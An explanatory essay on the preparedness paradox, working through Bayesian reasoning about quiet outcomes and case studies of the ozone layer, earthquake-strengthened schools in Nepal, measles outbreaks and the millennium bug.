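# The preparedness paradox: judging dangers that prevention may have removed

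## What is the preparedness paradox, and what does a quiet outcome prove?

The preparedness paradox is the tendency of successful prevention to make a danger look smaller than it was. People judge the danger by the harm they saw, and the prevention left little harm to see. The economist Alex Tabarrok illustrates this with the Titanic in *The Prophet's Paradox*, an April 2025 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. People blame the captain for hitting the iceberg, but Tabarrok asks how much credit he would have received for avoiding it. He would probably have received very little, because the passengers would have landed in New York with nothing in particular to be grateful for, and anyone who complained about the detour would have had no wreck to compare with the delay.

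A quiet outcome is any case in which a predicted disaster does not happen, for whatever reason. Prevention may have removed the danger, or the danger may never have existed, just as a ship may have a quiet voyage because the captain steered round an iceberg or because there was no iceberg on its course. People have argued for both explanations of the millennium bug (the date fault that many expected to bring down computers on 1 January 2000), of epidemics that stayed small, of the ozone layer's survival and, lately, of predicted harms from AI that have not occurred. Choosing between them requires knowing the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if nobody had taken the preventive action, and nobody can observe that.

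*Mechanics of pandemics* explains how the false impression arises with infectious disease. If a disease sends many of its victims to intensive care and hospitals have few beds, health authorities have to keep infections very low to avoid overwhelming the wards. At such low levels, hardly anyone has a friend who is ill. For example, if one person in 10,000 currently has the disease, someone with 150 acquaintances has about a 1.5% chance of knowing a case. Everyone else sees healthy neighbours living under restrictions. The more severe the disease, the lower authorities must keep infections, so personal experience is a worse guide to the more severe diseases.

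*How social learning shapes the efficacy of preventative health behaviors* describes how public demand to relax epidemic measures grows as the measures succeed, even before the threat has passed. Levees have a similar effect, but more slowly. People who live behind one come to think the land is safe from floods and build on it, which raises the losses if the levee ever fails.

### Where the name comes from

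The phrase "preparedness paradox" is older than its present meaning. General Omar Bradley used it in July 1949, in evidence to a congressional subcommittee that was considering a toll crossing of San Francisco Bay: "There is a preparedness paradox that continually confronts military planners." He was describing a budget problem, not one of hindsight. A country may bankrupt itself if it spends more on readiness each year than it can afford, but if it declines to spend, its army will not be fit for its missions.

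Later writers used the term "preparedness paradox" for other tensions. Aino Ruggiero and Marita Vos applied it in 2014 to communication about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism, where officials want to prepare the public but doubt the public's ability to act. In 2017 the consulting firm Roland Berger used it for a survey of aerospace and defence executives, most of whom felt well prepared for geopolitical changes they could not influence but poorly prepared for changes in technology, over which they had considerable influence.

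Today's sense spread with COVID-19, at first under more than one name. *The Paradox of Preparation*, a March 2020 post on the blog kottke.org, passed on a phrase that the broadcaster Chris Hayes had heard from a doctor, for the way preventive measures can seem a waste of time both before and after the event. The post notes that most people keep brushing their teeth after a dentist finds no cavities, but that effects are harder to gauge with COVID-19, climate change and the millennium bug. This pandemic was a slightly odd event to make the idea popular, because its outcome was not quiet. Conversable Economist's *prepping for the next pandemic* (2025) puts American deaths at more than one million. The idea fitted particular places and weeks in which early measures had kept hospital wards half empty.

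In the Marginal Revolution post about the Titanic, Tabarrok calls this the prophet's paradox: the more people believe a prophet before the event, the less credit the prophet gets afterward. The passage comes from a paper in the journal *Public Choice*. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025), the paper attributes the poor response to COVID-19 more to ordinary political incentives (short-sighted voters, gridlock, fear of blame) than to particular leaders. A critic of the paper had cited the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as exaggerated, because the predicted disaster never came. Tabarrok replied that one reason it never came was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries cut the chemicals that destroy ozone.

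The formula holds only if people who believe the warning act on it and the action works. A prophet whom everyone believes about a danger that doesn't exist will also get little credit, and will deserve none. The outcome alone can't distinguish this prophet from one whose warning prevented a real disaster.

### Rose's prevention paradox and the self-defeating prophecy

Two older ideas sit close to this one, and writers often run them together.

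In 1981 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the prevention paradox, in which a measure that greatly benefits a population offers little to each person who takes part. Rose's examples were seat belts and immunisation. The paradox arises because a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. In Rose's figures for Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of all births and so 51% of the affected babies. Mothers of 40 and over, whose individual risk was many times higher, had 13%. To prevent most cases of such a condition, a health service has to reach the many people at low risk, nearly all of whom would have been fine anyway. Even a rare harm can outweigh such a small benefit. In a World Health Organization trial of the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate, fatal complications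 at a rate of around one in 1,000 a year seem to have been enough for the drug to kill more people than it saved.

Rose's paradox concerns how a benefit is divided among people. Even if every driver knew exactly how many lives seat belts save in a year, each driver's own share of the benefit would still be tiny. The preparedness paradox would disappear with that knowledge, because it depends on people not knowing the total. The two are easy to confuse. *COVID-19 – An Opportunity to Redesign Health Policy Thinking*, a health-policy article of July 2020, observes that people undervalue or resent prevention because its benefits are hidden, and calls this a modern example of Rose's paradox, when it is an example of the preparedness paradox. Rose did remark that success in preventive medicine "is marked by a non-event", but he was explaining why doctors find the work discouraging. His remark may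 have contributed to the confusion.

A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that causes the actions that make it false. The classic case is in the Book of Jonah. Jonah at first refuses to announce the destruction of Nineveh because he fears that the inhabitants will repent and God will spare them. When he finally announces it, they repent and the city is spared. The philosopher Maarten Boudry applied the idea to COVID-19 in April 2020, in *Successful containment of coronavirus means we will learn less about it*. Boudry recounts that on 16 March a team at Imperial College London estimated that an unchecked epidemic would kill half a million people in Britain, and that the government's existing plan would still leave about 250,000 dead. Within days the government moved to much stricter measures. The lead author, Neil Ferguson, then lowered the expected toll, and sceptics announced that Ferguson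 had admitted to being wrong. But Ferguson had not changed the estimate for an epidemic without controls. Boudry argues that critics of the lockdown have to judge it against the deaths that would have occurred without it, rather than by the actual toll. Boudry also grants that the forecast may have been wrong because of a bad assumption in the model.

So the self-defeating prophecy is a matter of what a forecast does to an event, and the preparedness paradox is a matter of what people conclude afterwards. Either can occur alone. A levee can make a floodplain look safe without any prophet. The people of Nineveh, for their part, had no doubt about why they were still alive. (They also had an advantage over everyone else in this position, since the story says outright what God would have done. How to score a forecaster without that information is a problem of its own.)

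### How far a quiet outcome should move belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a definite answer once someone supplies three numbers. The first is the prior, the probability that the danger was real as it stood before the outcome was known. Let d be the chance of disaster if the danger is real and nobody acts. Let e be the share of that chance that the action removes, so that e = 0 means useless work and e = 1 means complete protection. With the action in place, a real danger still has a chance d(1 − e) of turning into a disaster. Therefore:

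P(quiet, if the danger is real) = 1 − d(1 − e)

P(quiet, if there is no danger) = 1

By Bayes' rule, the new odds that the danger was real equal the old odds times the ratio of these two probabilities, which is 1 − d(1 − e).

Someone who is undecided about a grave warning, with d = 0.9, starts with a 50% belief in the danger. If nobody acts and nothing happens, the multiplier is 0.1, so even odds become one to ten and belief falls to about 9%, which rightly comes close to refuting the warning. If people do act, and their work removes 95% of the risk, the multiplier is 1 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.955. Belief then falls only to about 49%, because a quiet outcome is very weak evidence against the warning when prevention was this effective.

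| Share of the risk removed (e) | Chance of a quiet outcome if the danger is real | Belief in the danger afterwards (from 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 45% |
| 0.95 | 95.5% | 49% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |

The last column never goes above 50%. The multiplier cannot exceed 1, so a quiet outcome can never be evidence *for* the danger. It leaves belief in the danger unchanged if protection was perfect, and lowers it a little otherwise. Someone who defends a prevention programme by pointing to the calm that followed may be right about the danger, but needs other evidence for it.

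The value of d also matters, though people tend to forget it. Many serious warnings concern a disaster that is unlikely even if the danger is real, so d is small. With d = 0.1 and no action, one quiet year lowers belief in the danger only from 50% to about 47%. Sceptics who treat a single uneventful year as a refutation of such a warning are therefore mistaken even when nobody has tried to prevent the disaster. Ten quiet years in a row without action would lower belief to about 26%, if each year is an independent trial at the same odds.

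The reasoning so far treats the danger as either real or absent, but most disputes are about its size. The same reasoning applies to a choice between a large danger and a small one. Effective prevention makes a quiet outcome likely in both cases, so the outcome does little to show which view is right.

### When nobody knows whether the work did anything

The result above depended mostly on the figure of 95%, which is usually what people dispute in a real case. Suppose the undecided person is also undecided about the remedy. They give a 50% chance to no danger, a 25% chance to a real danger that the work removes completely, and a 25% chance to a real danger that the work does not reduce at all. The value of d is still 0.9, and nothing happens.

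| Possibility | Before | Chance of a quiet outcome | Before × chance | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No danger | 50% | 1 | 0.500 | 65% |
| Real danger, fully effective work | 25% | 1 | 0.250 | 32% |
| Real danger, useless work | 25% | 0.1 | 0.025 | 3% |

(The last column is each product divided by their total, 0.775.)

Belief that the danger was real has dropped from 50% to about 35%. The table gave the same figure for work known to remove half the risk, because the uncertain work also removes half on average. Assuming the danger was real, the chance that the work succeeded has risen from 50% to about 91%, because the probability that the danger was real and the work succeeded is now 32%, compared with 3% that it was real and the work failed. If d were closer to 1, the 91% would be closer to 100%.

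It is now nearly certain that the work succeeded if the danger was real, but less likely than before that the danger was real, even though the two claims seem to support each other. The probability that the danger was real *and* the work removed it, which is what a defender of the programme would like to claim, has risen from 25% to 32%.

A quiet outcome nearly rules out the possibility that the danger was real and the preventive work was useless. It doesn't help us decide whether there was no danger or the work removed it, which is what the public argument is about. Both of those possibilities make a quiet outcome certain, so the odds between them remain two to one.

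### Two opposite errors

One error is to dismiss a danger that prevention removed. The critic takes the 9% from the calculation, which is for a case where nobody acted, and applies it to a case where many people did. Boudry gives an example from early 2020, when some commentators cited the low death rates among known COVID-19 cases in South Korea and Singapore as a sign that the world was overestimating the virus. Those countries had tested most widely and acted fast, so their low rates could not show how the disease would behave where governments did neither.

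The opposite error is to credit preventive work that removed no danger. Quiet Babylon's *Averting Disaster*, a 2011 blog post, retells an old joke about a man selling tiger repellent in New York City, who can truthfully point to the absence of tigers as evidence that it works. People reject his claim only because they already know that Manhattan has no tigers to repel. The post then has a defender of vaccination programmes make the same argument in almost the same words. In that case the conclusion is correct, but it is justified by separate evidence about the disease and the vaccine. Where such evidence is thin, the argument is much harder to judge. The post reports that a quick search through articles on the millennium bug did not make clear whether the effort had averted a crisis or the fear had been ridiculous from the start.

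Correcting the first error can lead to the second. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies risk, lists past epidemics that killed fewer people than the authorities' worst-case scenarios, including the 2009 swine flu. Boudry faults him for not asking whether the authorities' actions had reduced the deaths. The complaint is fair, but the fact that officials acted in 2009 is not evidence that they saved many lives, because a mild virus would have produced the same low count. Neither Gigerenzer's list nor Boudry's objection can show whether the fears were justified.

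The errors also have different consequences. People who make the first are likely to cut the protection that kept them safe. People who make the second keep using a remedy that does nothing or, like clofibrate, does harm. A general rule of trusting either the alarmed or the sceptics only swaps one consequence for the other. To shift the two-to-one odds, an investigator needs evidence that prevention does not erase: faults that repairers found, outcomes in similar places that did little, failures that slipped through, a cause that someone has tested, or a harm that came back when the work stopped.

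## How can anyone show that a disaster was prevented?

Ozone in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that burns skin and causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up and destroy this ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which they tightened several times until it had stopped nearly all production of CFCs. Most people never noticed any harm, and some commentators, including the critic whom Tabarrok answered on Marginal Revolution, still cite ozone as a scare that came to nothing.

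The absence of a disaster can't show whether they are right, but plenty of other evidence remains. Ozone is a good case for trying out the five kinds of evidence, because some of them are strong in this case and one is almost absent.

### Defects found and removed

An inspector who finds a cracked bolt in a bridge has shown that at least one fault was real. Such defects are often the most plentiful evidence that prevention leaves behind, and they rule out the simplest sceptical claim, that there was nothing to fix. They don't show what the faults would have done. The bridge may have had forty other bolts to carry the load, and many faults in a large system would have caused only a nuisance. The people who count faults also often earn a living by finding them, which gives them a reason to overcount. A list of defects is much stronger evidence if somebody recorded what each one did when left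 unfixed.

In the ozone case, the defect was the CFCs themselves. By the early 1970s scientists had measured them in the air over the open Atlantic, far from any factory, which left no doubt that they were accumulating. But CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, which is one reason manufacturers liked them, so their presence in the air did not show that they would do any damage.

### A cause that someone has tested

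To connect the gas with the damage, somebody had to test the mechanism, that is, to show that the cause can produce the harm without relying on the outcome in dispute. Molina and Rowland reasoned that because nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down, they survive long enough to reach the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) takes one oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃), and then gives it up to a loose oxygen atom (O):

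Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reactions do not use up the chlorine, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Chemists could measure the speed of these reactions in a laboratory, regardless of what was happening in the atmosphere.

Scientists can be right about how something causes harm and still misjudge how much harm it does. A chemical that kills cells in a dish may be harmless at any dose people encounter. With ozone, scientists underestimated the effect. The theory of 1974 led them to expect a gradual thinning, and nobody predicted a hole. Instruments had detected the drop over Antarctica before 1985, but scientists took the readings for errors. In 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third.

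Their measurements showed the loss but not its cause. Some scientists blamed changes in the winds, and others blamed the sun. In August and September 1987 a NASA research aircraft flew from Chile into the depleted region and recorded chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) rising steeply just where ozone fell. The rival explanations gave no reason to expect this pattern. Scientists also worked out what the original theory had left out. According to NOAA (2026), the American oceans and atmosphere agency, a ring of wind traps very cold air over Antarctica in winter, clouds form in it, and reactions involving the cloud particles let chlorine destroy ozone much faster.

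Governments adopted the treaty on 16 September 1987, while those flights were still under way. They based their decision on a tested mechanism and an unexplained hole, before anyone had published the measurements that linked the two.

### Failures that slipped through

The hole is also a residual failure, a harm of the predicted kind that prevention missed. The treaty could not remove the CFCs already in the air, so the hole still opens each spring. This visible damage is strong evidence against the claim that CFCs could never have hurt the ozone layer.

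The failures that remain despite prevention are much weaker evidence of how bad things would have become. Many failures can mean that the danger was severe or only that the prevention was poor, and their number also changes for unrelated reasons, as the Antarctic ozone hole did between 2025 and 2026. The World Meteorological Organization, or WMO (2026), ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, the region was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to NOAA, averaging about 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. The ring of wind around Antarctica was unusually strong and wide in 2026 and enclosed more cold air, while the ozone-destroying chemicals had not come back.

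So a sceptic could have used 2025 to argue that the problem was minor, and an alarmist could have used 2026 to argue that the treaty had failed, but both would have been basing their conclusions on the weather. A more useful estimate keeps the weather of 2026 and changes only the chemistry. The atmospheric scientist Paul Newman estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger, or roughly 10 to 20%, if ozone-destroying chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak. Even this understates what the treaty achieved, since without it the chemicals would presumably not have peaked in 2000.

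### A comparison group, or a computer in place of one

Usually the most direct way to learn what would have happened without prevention is to find people, places or systems that faced the same danger and did little about it. If they suffered and the protected group did not, the danger was probably real and the protection probably worked. But the groups may differ in some other respect. A town that spends nothing on flood defences may be the town on the hill. Protection can also leak from one group to the other. An unvaccinated child in a well-vaccinated school rarely meets the virus, so a comparison inside that school makes the vaccine look pointless. (People have the same argument about Italy, which prepared little for the millennium bug and suffered little from it.)

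This kind of evidence barely exists for ozone, because winds mix the CFCs from every country and there is no second atmosphere in which governments did nothing. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated one. Their model calculates chemistry, sunlight and air movement together, so that each affects the others over time. This interaction matters because ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight. When some ozone is lost, the air cools and circulates differently, which changes how fast the rest disappears. The team let production of ozone-destroying chemicals grow by 3% a year without regulation.

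In this simulated world, 17% of the ozone present in 1980 is gone by 2020, and 67% by 2065. Severe loss over the poles lasts all year instead of one season. In the lower stratosphere above the tropics, ozone holds steady until about 2053, then falls almost to zero within five years because the air there has become cold enough for the kind of reactions that now produce the Antarctic hole. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn have more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

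The chemistry in such a model is based on laboratory measurements and observations of the real atmosphere. The 3% growth rate is a guess about what industry would have done, and it has no comparable support. Anything that grows by 3% a year is about 3.3 times as large after 40 years and 12 times as large after 85, so the figure for 2065 depends much more on the guess than the figure for 2020 does. Someone who thinks demand for CFCs would have levelled off can reasonably discount the 2065 figure but still has to account for the 2020 one.

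The simulation also leaves out any human response. With a sixth of the ozone layer gone and sunburn getting worse, governments would surely have done something, even if they had ignored the warnings of the 1980s. The model's 2065 therefore shows the result of never acting, which isn't quite what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol. The simulation is very good evidence against the claim that CFCs were harmless, but it shows much less about the Protocol's effect if countries would otherwise have reached the same agreement in 1997. The treaty's advantage over a later treaty must be smaller than its advantage over none, though not necessarily small, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Agreement in 1987 wasn't certain either. Richard Stolarski, a member of the team, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the Protocol to work as well as it has.

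### Counting deaths in an earthquake that did less harm

Disaster researchers have turned this way of thinking into a general method, which Rabonza, Lin and Lallemant (2022) call probabilistic downward counterfactual analysis in *Learning From Success, Not Catastrophe*. "Downward" means that the imagined history is worse than the real one. Analysts split the causes of loss into hazard (how hard the ground shakes at each place), exposure (who and what is there) and vulnerability (how easily the buildings fall at that level of shaking). They model the event as it happened, model it again without the preventive work but with everything else unchanged, and count the difference in average losses as the benefit. Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020) had earlier proposed applying downward counterfactuals to AI incidents in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*.

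Their example is a programme that began strengthening school buildings in Nepal in 1997. By the time of the magnitude 7.8 Gorkha earthquake in 2015 it had reached 300 schools, and none of them collapsed or needed major repairs. The team had detailed records for 70 of these schools, all in the Kathmandu Valley. For each school they multiplied three numbers, and then added up the results:

expected deaths = people inside × chance of collapse × share of occupants killed in a collapse

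A short calculation gives a rough estimate of the lives saved. The 70 schools held an average of 134 people each during a school day. Peak ground acceleration at their sites ranged from 0.065 to 0.149 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, so 0.10 g is a reasonable middle value. In the model, an unstrengthened brick or stone school has a 50% chance of collapsing at 0.55 g and about a 1.25% chance at 0.10 g. The team assumed that a collapse kills 20% of the people inside. Without strengthening, the expected number of deaths is therefore 70 × 134 × 0.0125 × 0.20, or about 23. The full school-by-school calculation gives 25. The same formula gives almost no deaths for strengthened buildings, so the estimate is 25 lives saved.

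The team calculated the saving of 25 lives as if the earthquake had struck on a school day. It struck on a Saturday, when the schools were nearly empty, so there are not 25 people alive today because of the programme. By the team's figures, Nepalese schools are in session for 1,320 of the 8,760 hours in a year, or 15% of the time, so the expected saving for the same earthquake at a random hour is about four lives. That figure is arguably the fairer measure of the programme's value in that earthquake, since nobody who strengthens a school knows when an earthquake will strike.

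The calculation also casts some doubt on the most obvious evidence for the programme, which is that none of the 70 strengthened schools collapsed. In the rough version, 70 unstrengthened schools would have had about 0.9 collapses on average, and around a 40% chance of none. The fact that none of the strengthened schools needed major repairs is probably stronger evidence, because lesser damage is much more common than collapse.

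The estimate depends heavily on which map of the shaking the model uses. With a different map, from the US Geological Survey, it rises from 25 lives to 68, because the chance of collapse climbs steeply with the shaking, from about 0.25% at the site with the weakest shaking to about 4% at the site with the strongest. Rabonza and colleagues prefer the lower estimate because the map behind it accounts better for the surprisingly light damage in Kathmandu.

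The other inputs vary in quality. The collapse rates for unstrengthened schools draw on surveys of real damage to Nepalese schools, which give the model a kind of comparison group. The rates for strengthened schools come from structural calculations for one type of repair. The 20% death rate comes from the National Society for Earthquake Technology, the organisation that led the strengthening programme, and halving it would halve the estimate of lives saved. However, the team left out deaths in partial collapses and had no data on another 90 strengthened schools in the valley, and both omissions lower the estimate.

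The method also works before a disaster. The same team simulated 100,000 years of earthquakes for 5,029 school buildings in the valley and found an average of 13 deaths a year with none of the buildings strengthened, and one a year with all of them strengthened. *Shedding light on avoided disasters* (2022), a companion paper for the United Nations by Lallemant, Rabonza, Lin and colleagues, argues for recording such "probabilistic lives saved". Forward-looking estimates are more useful than retrospective ones to a government deciding what to build, but they are harder to check because no earthquake has yet tested them.

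### What happens when the work stops

A relapse, in which the harm returns after prevention lapses, comes closest to an experiment. Measles is an example. By 2000, doctors had vaccinated so many American children that health authorities declared the disease eliminated from the United States, meaning that it no longer spread there continuously. A parent of a young child could then go through life without seeing a case and reasonably wonder what the vaccine was for. Between the school years 2019–20 and 2024–25, coverage among American children starting school fell from about 95%, roughly the level that stops measles spreading, to below 93%. In some communities it is far lower.

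In January 2025 measles broke out in one of these communities in West Texas. The outbreak reached 762 cases and killed two children. The United States recorded more than 2,000 cases that year, the most in over three decades, and Canada lost its elimination status in November. In January 2026 an outbreak in South Carolina became larger than the one in Texas.

These outbreaks show that measles had not become harmless or died out by itself. About nine in ten patients were unvaccinated or had no record of vaccination, while about nine in ten people in the surrounding population were vaccinated. If the vaccine did nothing, the two groups should have had similar vaccination rates. The difference probably exaggerates how well the vaccine protects an individual, since unvaccinated people tend to live near one another and so are exposed to the virus more often, but clustering alone can hardly explain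 so large a difference.

Relapses can mislead as well. Something else may have changed at the same time, such as the number of infected travellers arriving from abroad. While most people still have protection, the size of a relapse is also a poor guide to the size of the original danger, such as the millions of measles infections and several hundred deaths a year in the United States before the vaccine. A relapse may also come long after prevention lapses. Vaccinated adults stay immune for decades, so a country can neglect its children's vaccinations for years before the disease returns, and in those years the sceptics seem to be right. Relapses also harm people, so it would be unethical to cause one deliberately as a test.

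In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11, an ozone-depleting gas used in making insulating foam, was disappearing from the air only about half as fast as before 2012. Countries were reporting almost no production, yet emissions had gone up by about a quarter. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back, too soon for the increase to do visible harm to the ozone layer. A quarter of a century after the Montreal Protocol, some manufacturers still found CFC-11 worth making illegally, even though substitutes were available. This suggests that legal production would have lasted a good deal longer without the treaty.

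The ozone layer is recovering slowly. Ozone-destroying chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. If current policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the official 2022 scientific assessment, which WMO cites. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

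Recovery could come later than those dates. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that the 2022 assessment found unexpectedly large emissions of some CFCs still used as feedstock (raw material for other chemicals). According to new research covered in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), rising feedstock emissions, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to ten years.

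Scientists caught the rise in CFC-11 emissions only because they had kept sampling the air after the problem seemed to be over. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing. With fewer instruments, another illegal factory could run much longer before anyone noticed, and the ozone layer would seem just as safe in the meantime.

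### When prevention produces evidence

Prevention doesn't always hide a danger. In *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox*, Grace Kind (2025) imagines two civilisations that face the same risk from asteroids. Civilisation A searches the sky and occasionally finds and deflects an asteroid on a collision course, so its people have good reason to think their programme worthwhile. Civilisation B thinks the risk too small to bother with and doesn't look. It sees no asteroids and concludes that ignoring them was sensible. If B is wrong, an impact destroys it and nobody is left to correct the mistake.

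Suppose that civilisation A deflects dangerous asteroids, civilisation B does not, and an asteroid large enough to end a civilisation arrives once in a thousand years on average. After 5,000 years, A will have recorded about five deflections. B has less than a 1% chance of lasting that long, but if it does, its records will show no impacts, exactly as they would if such asteroids came once in a million years. A's records would be very different at that lower rate, because it would almost certainly have had nothing to deflect. The civilisation that took the danger seriously therefore ends up with much more evidence of it, which is the reverse of the preparedness paradox.

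Kind's explanation is that extinction removes the observers who would have learned that neglect was a mistake, so neglect looks better to those who practise it than it is. That applies only to dangers that leave no survivors. If asteroids occasionally destroyed a province instead, B would soon learn about them. But A would still learn faster and with far less damage, because it would know about each asteroid before it landed. This advantage doesn't depend on extinction, so it also applies to ordinary dangers.

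Whether anyone can show that a disaster was prevented depends on how the prevention works. A's astronomers have to find an asteroid before they can deflect it, so they can calculate from its orbit where it would have gone otherwise. Similarly, after every flood, people can use the reading from a river gauge beside a levee to work out how high the water would have stood in the street. Vaccination doesn't identify the individual cases it prevents. When an immune child is exposed to the virus and doesn't get sick, neither the child nor the doctor finds out about the exposure. The ban on CFCs acted even earlier, by preventing most of the chemicals from being made, so the emissions it prevented can't be counted in the air.

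Even a civilisation like A can overestimate how many disasters it has prevented. Suppose its astronomers deflect every asteroid with at least a 1% chance of hitting. If most of these are near the 1% mark, a hundred deflections prevent only about one impact, and an official who claims to have averted a hundred disasters overstates the number by a factor of about a hundred. The astronomers also have budgets to defend, but a rival observatory can check their claims by tracking the same asteroid and repeating the calculation before anyone moves it. Outsiders can seldom check a security service's claim to have foiled a plot in this way, and the plotters might have lost their nerve anyway.

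Planners can sometimes design a prevention programme so that its effect can be measured. If a government can't afford to strengthen every school at once, it can choose the order by lot. If an earthquake then strikes before the work is finished, the schools still waiting are a fair comparison group. When the danger is a defect in a machine, the repairers can trigger the failure in an unrepaired copy. A programmer who found a date fault in the 1990s could load the unrepaired program onto a spare computer, set the clock to 1 January 2000 and watch what it did.

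## Was the millennium bug a disaster averted or a false alarm?

In mid-1997 Chrysler set the clocks at its Sterling Heights assembly plant to 31 December 1999 to see what would happen. The security system shut down and would not let anyone in or out, and the time clocks failed, so the company could not have worked out what to pay its staff. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the bug, describes the test in his lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). (Y2K, short for "year 2000", was the bug's usual name.) When 1 January 2000 came, very little went wrong anywhere, and people have argued ever since about how much the repairs had to do with it.

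### How two missing digits could stop a computer

Programmers in the 1960s had good reason to write 1967 as 67. Data often sat on punched cards with 80 columns, computer storage was very expensive, and few programmers imagined that anyone would still be running their work in 2000. The habit outlived the punched cards. It does no harm while both dates in a calculation fall in the same century, but suppose a payroll program works out the age of an employee's child, born in 1995:

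in 1999: 99 − 95 = 4

in 2000: 00 − 95 = −95

In January 2000, the payroll software at Berlin's German Opera calculated a child's age as 95 and denied the parents a subsidy for families with children. A program that stores years as two digits would get that age for a child born in 1995 if it subtracted 95 from 00 and dropped the minus sign.

The bug caused failures before 2000 in calculations that used future dates. In 1997, an affected card machine would calculate that a bank card expiring in 2000 had 00 − 97 = −97 years left, and reject it as expired. Visa found that about one machine in ten could not handle such cards and asked its member banks to stop issuing them for a while. Similar faults appeared throughout the 1990s.

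Repairers had three main options: widen every year to four digits, add a rule to each program for working out the century, or replace the whole system. Widening the years was the cleanest solution, but programs, files and all the connected systems had to be changed together. Adding a rule, called windowing, was quicker and cheaper because the data could stay as it was. Under a typical rule, a program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999, so it mistakes 2020 for 1920.

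Correcting one date in one program is easy, but it was hard to find every date in millions of lines of code, much of it undocumented, before a fixed deadline. Thomas once spoke to the 60 heads of computing in a large British group of companies and found that none of them felt sure they could rebuild their key systems without introducing new errors.

Histories of the bug often begin with a 1971 warning by Robert Bemer, who helped to create COBOL, the business programming language most associated with the fault. The Computer History Museum credits Bemer with an article that year in Honeywell's computer journal. But that article, *What's the Date?* (1971), is mostly about whether to write the day, month or year first. One note permits two-digit years and advises "extreme caution" in using them for mechanical processing, but doesn't mention the year 2000. Bemer later said the warning came in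 a 1979 article called "Time and the Computer", which a timeline in Time magazine also lists as the first widely published prediction. Bemer added that nobody would have had to worry if programmers had described a year in COBOL as four digits ("PIC 9999") instead of two ("PIC 99").

Most organisations started work on the bug in the second half of the 1990s. The US government and businesses spent about $100 billion, of which $8.5 billion was federal, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Worldwide estimates range from $200 billion to $500 billion and are little better than guesses. Some of the money went on new computers that their owners would have bought within two or three years anyway, so the true cost of the bug was lower than these totals.

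### What the repairers found

Some of the defects sound alarming. Britain's Ministry of Defence discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. A Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, expecting them to run normally, and they shut the reactor down. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have made ships lose their steering. BP Exploration told its consultants that one fault they found on its oil platforms had justified the whole programme.

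Only the last of these comes from Thomas's own team. Thomas took the Rapier story from a newspaper, and the Swedish and Coast Guard stories from a website that collected such reports. Thomas also had a professional stake in the work, but was frank in the lecture about the trade's bad behaviour, saying that some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, to make customers replace it.

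At Chrysler and in Sweden, people let the fault occur and recorded the result, but even these cases need careful interpretation. The Swedish reactor went into its safe state by shutting down, so the likely harm was lost electricity. The electronic doors at the Chrysler factory jammed, but a locksmith could have opened them.

The locksmith is roughly the view of Ross Anderson, a computer scientist who sat on Cambridge University's committee for the bug. In July 1998 Anderson gave the university's departments a set of forecasts, which Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, describes as fairly typical of engineers working on the problem at the time:

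| Forecast in July 1998 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption across Britain, such as power cuts of more than 48 hours | 5% |
| Lesser but still significant disruption, such as the failure of some local utilities | 15% |
| Disruption caused indirectly, by business failures overseas | 60% |
| No measurable damage to the economy | 20% |

Anderson's 5% forecast was for a Britain where repairs were well under way, so it is not an estimate of what would have happened if nobody had acted. Anderson had also bought a secluded house in the country with a wood-fired stove and a well, partly because of the bug.

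Then the departments checked their equipment. The university had more than a hundred departments and institutes and about thirty colleges, which treated patients, ran particle accelerators, kept biological specimens frozen and let rooms. Most of their systems were fine. Many of the faulty ones only needed the date reset by hand in January, and others would show a wrong date that no one would look at. A few had to be replaced, including some laboratory radiation counters, two door-entry systems and three burglar alarms. Anderson concluded that none of the bugs found would have had a serious impact on the university even if everyone had ignored them until January 2000, and that the average small business owner who was doing nothing was acting quite rationally.

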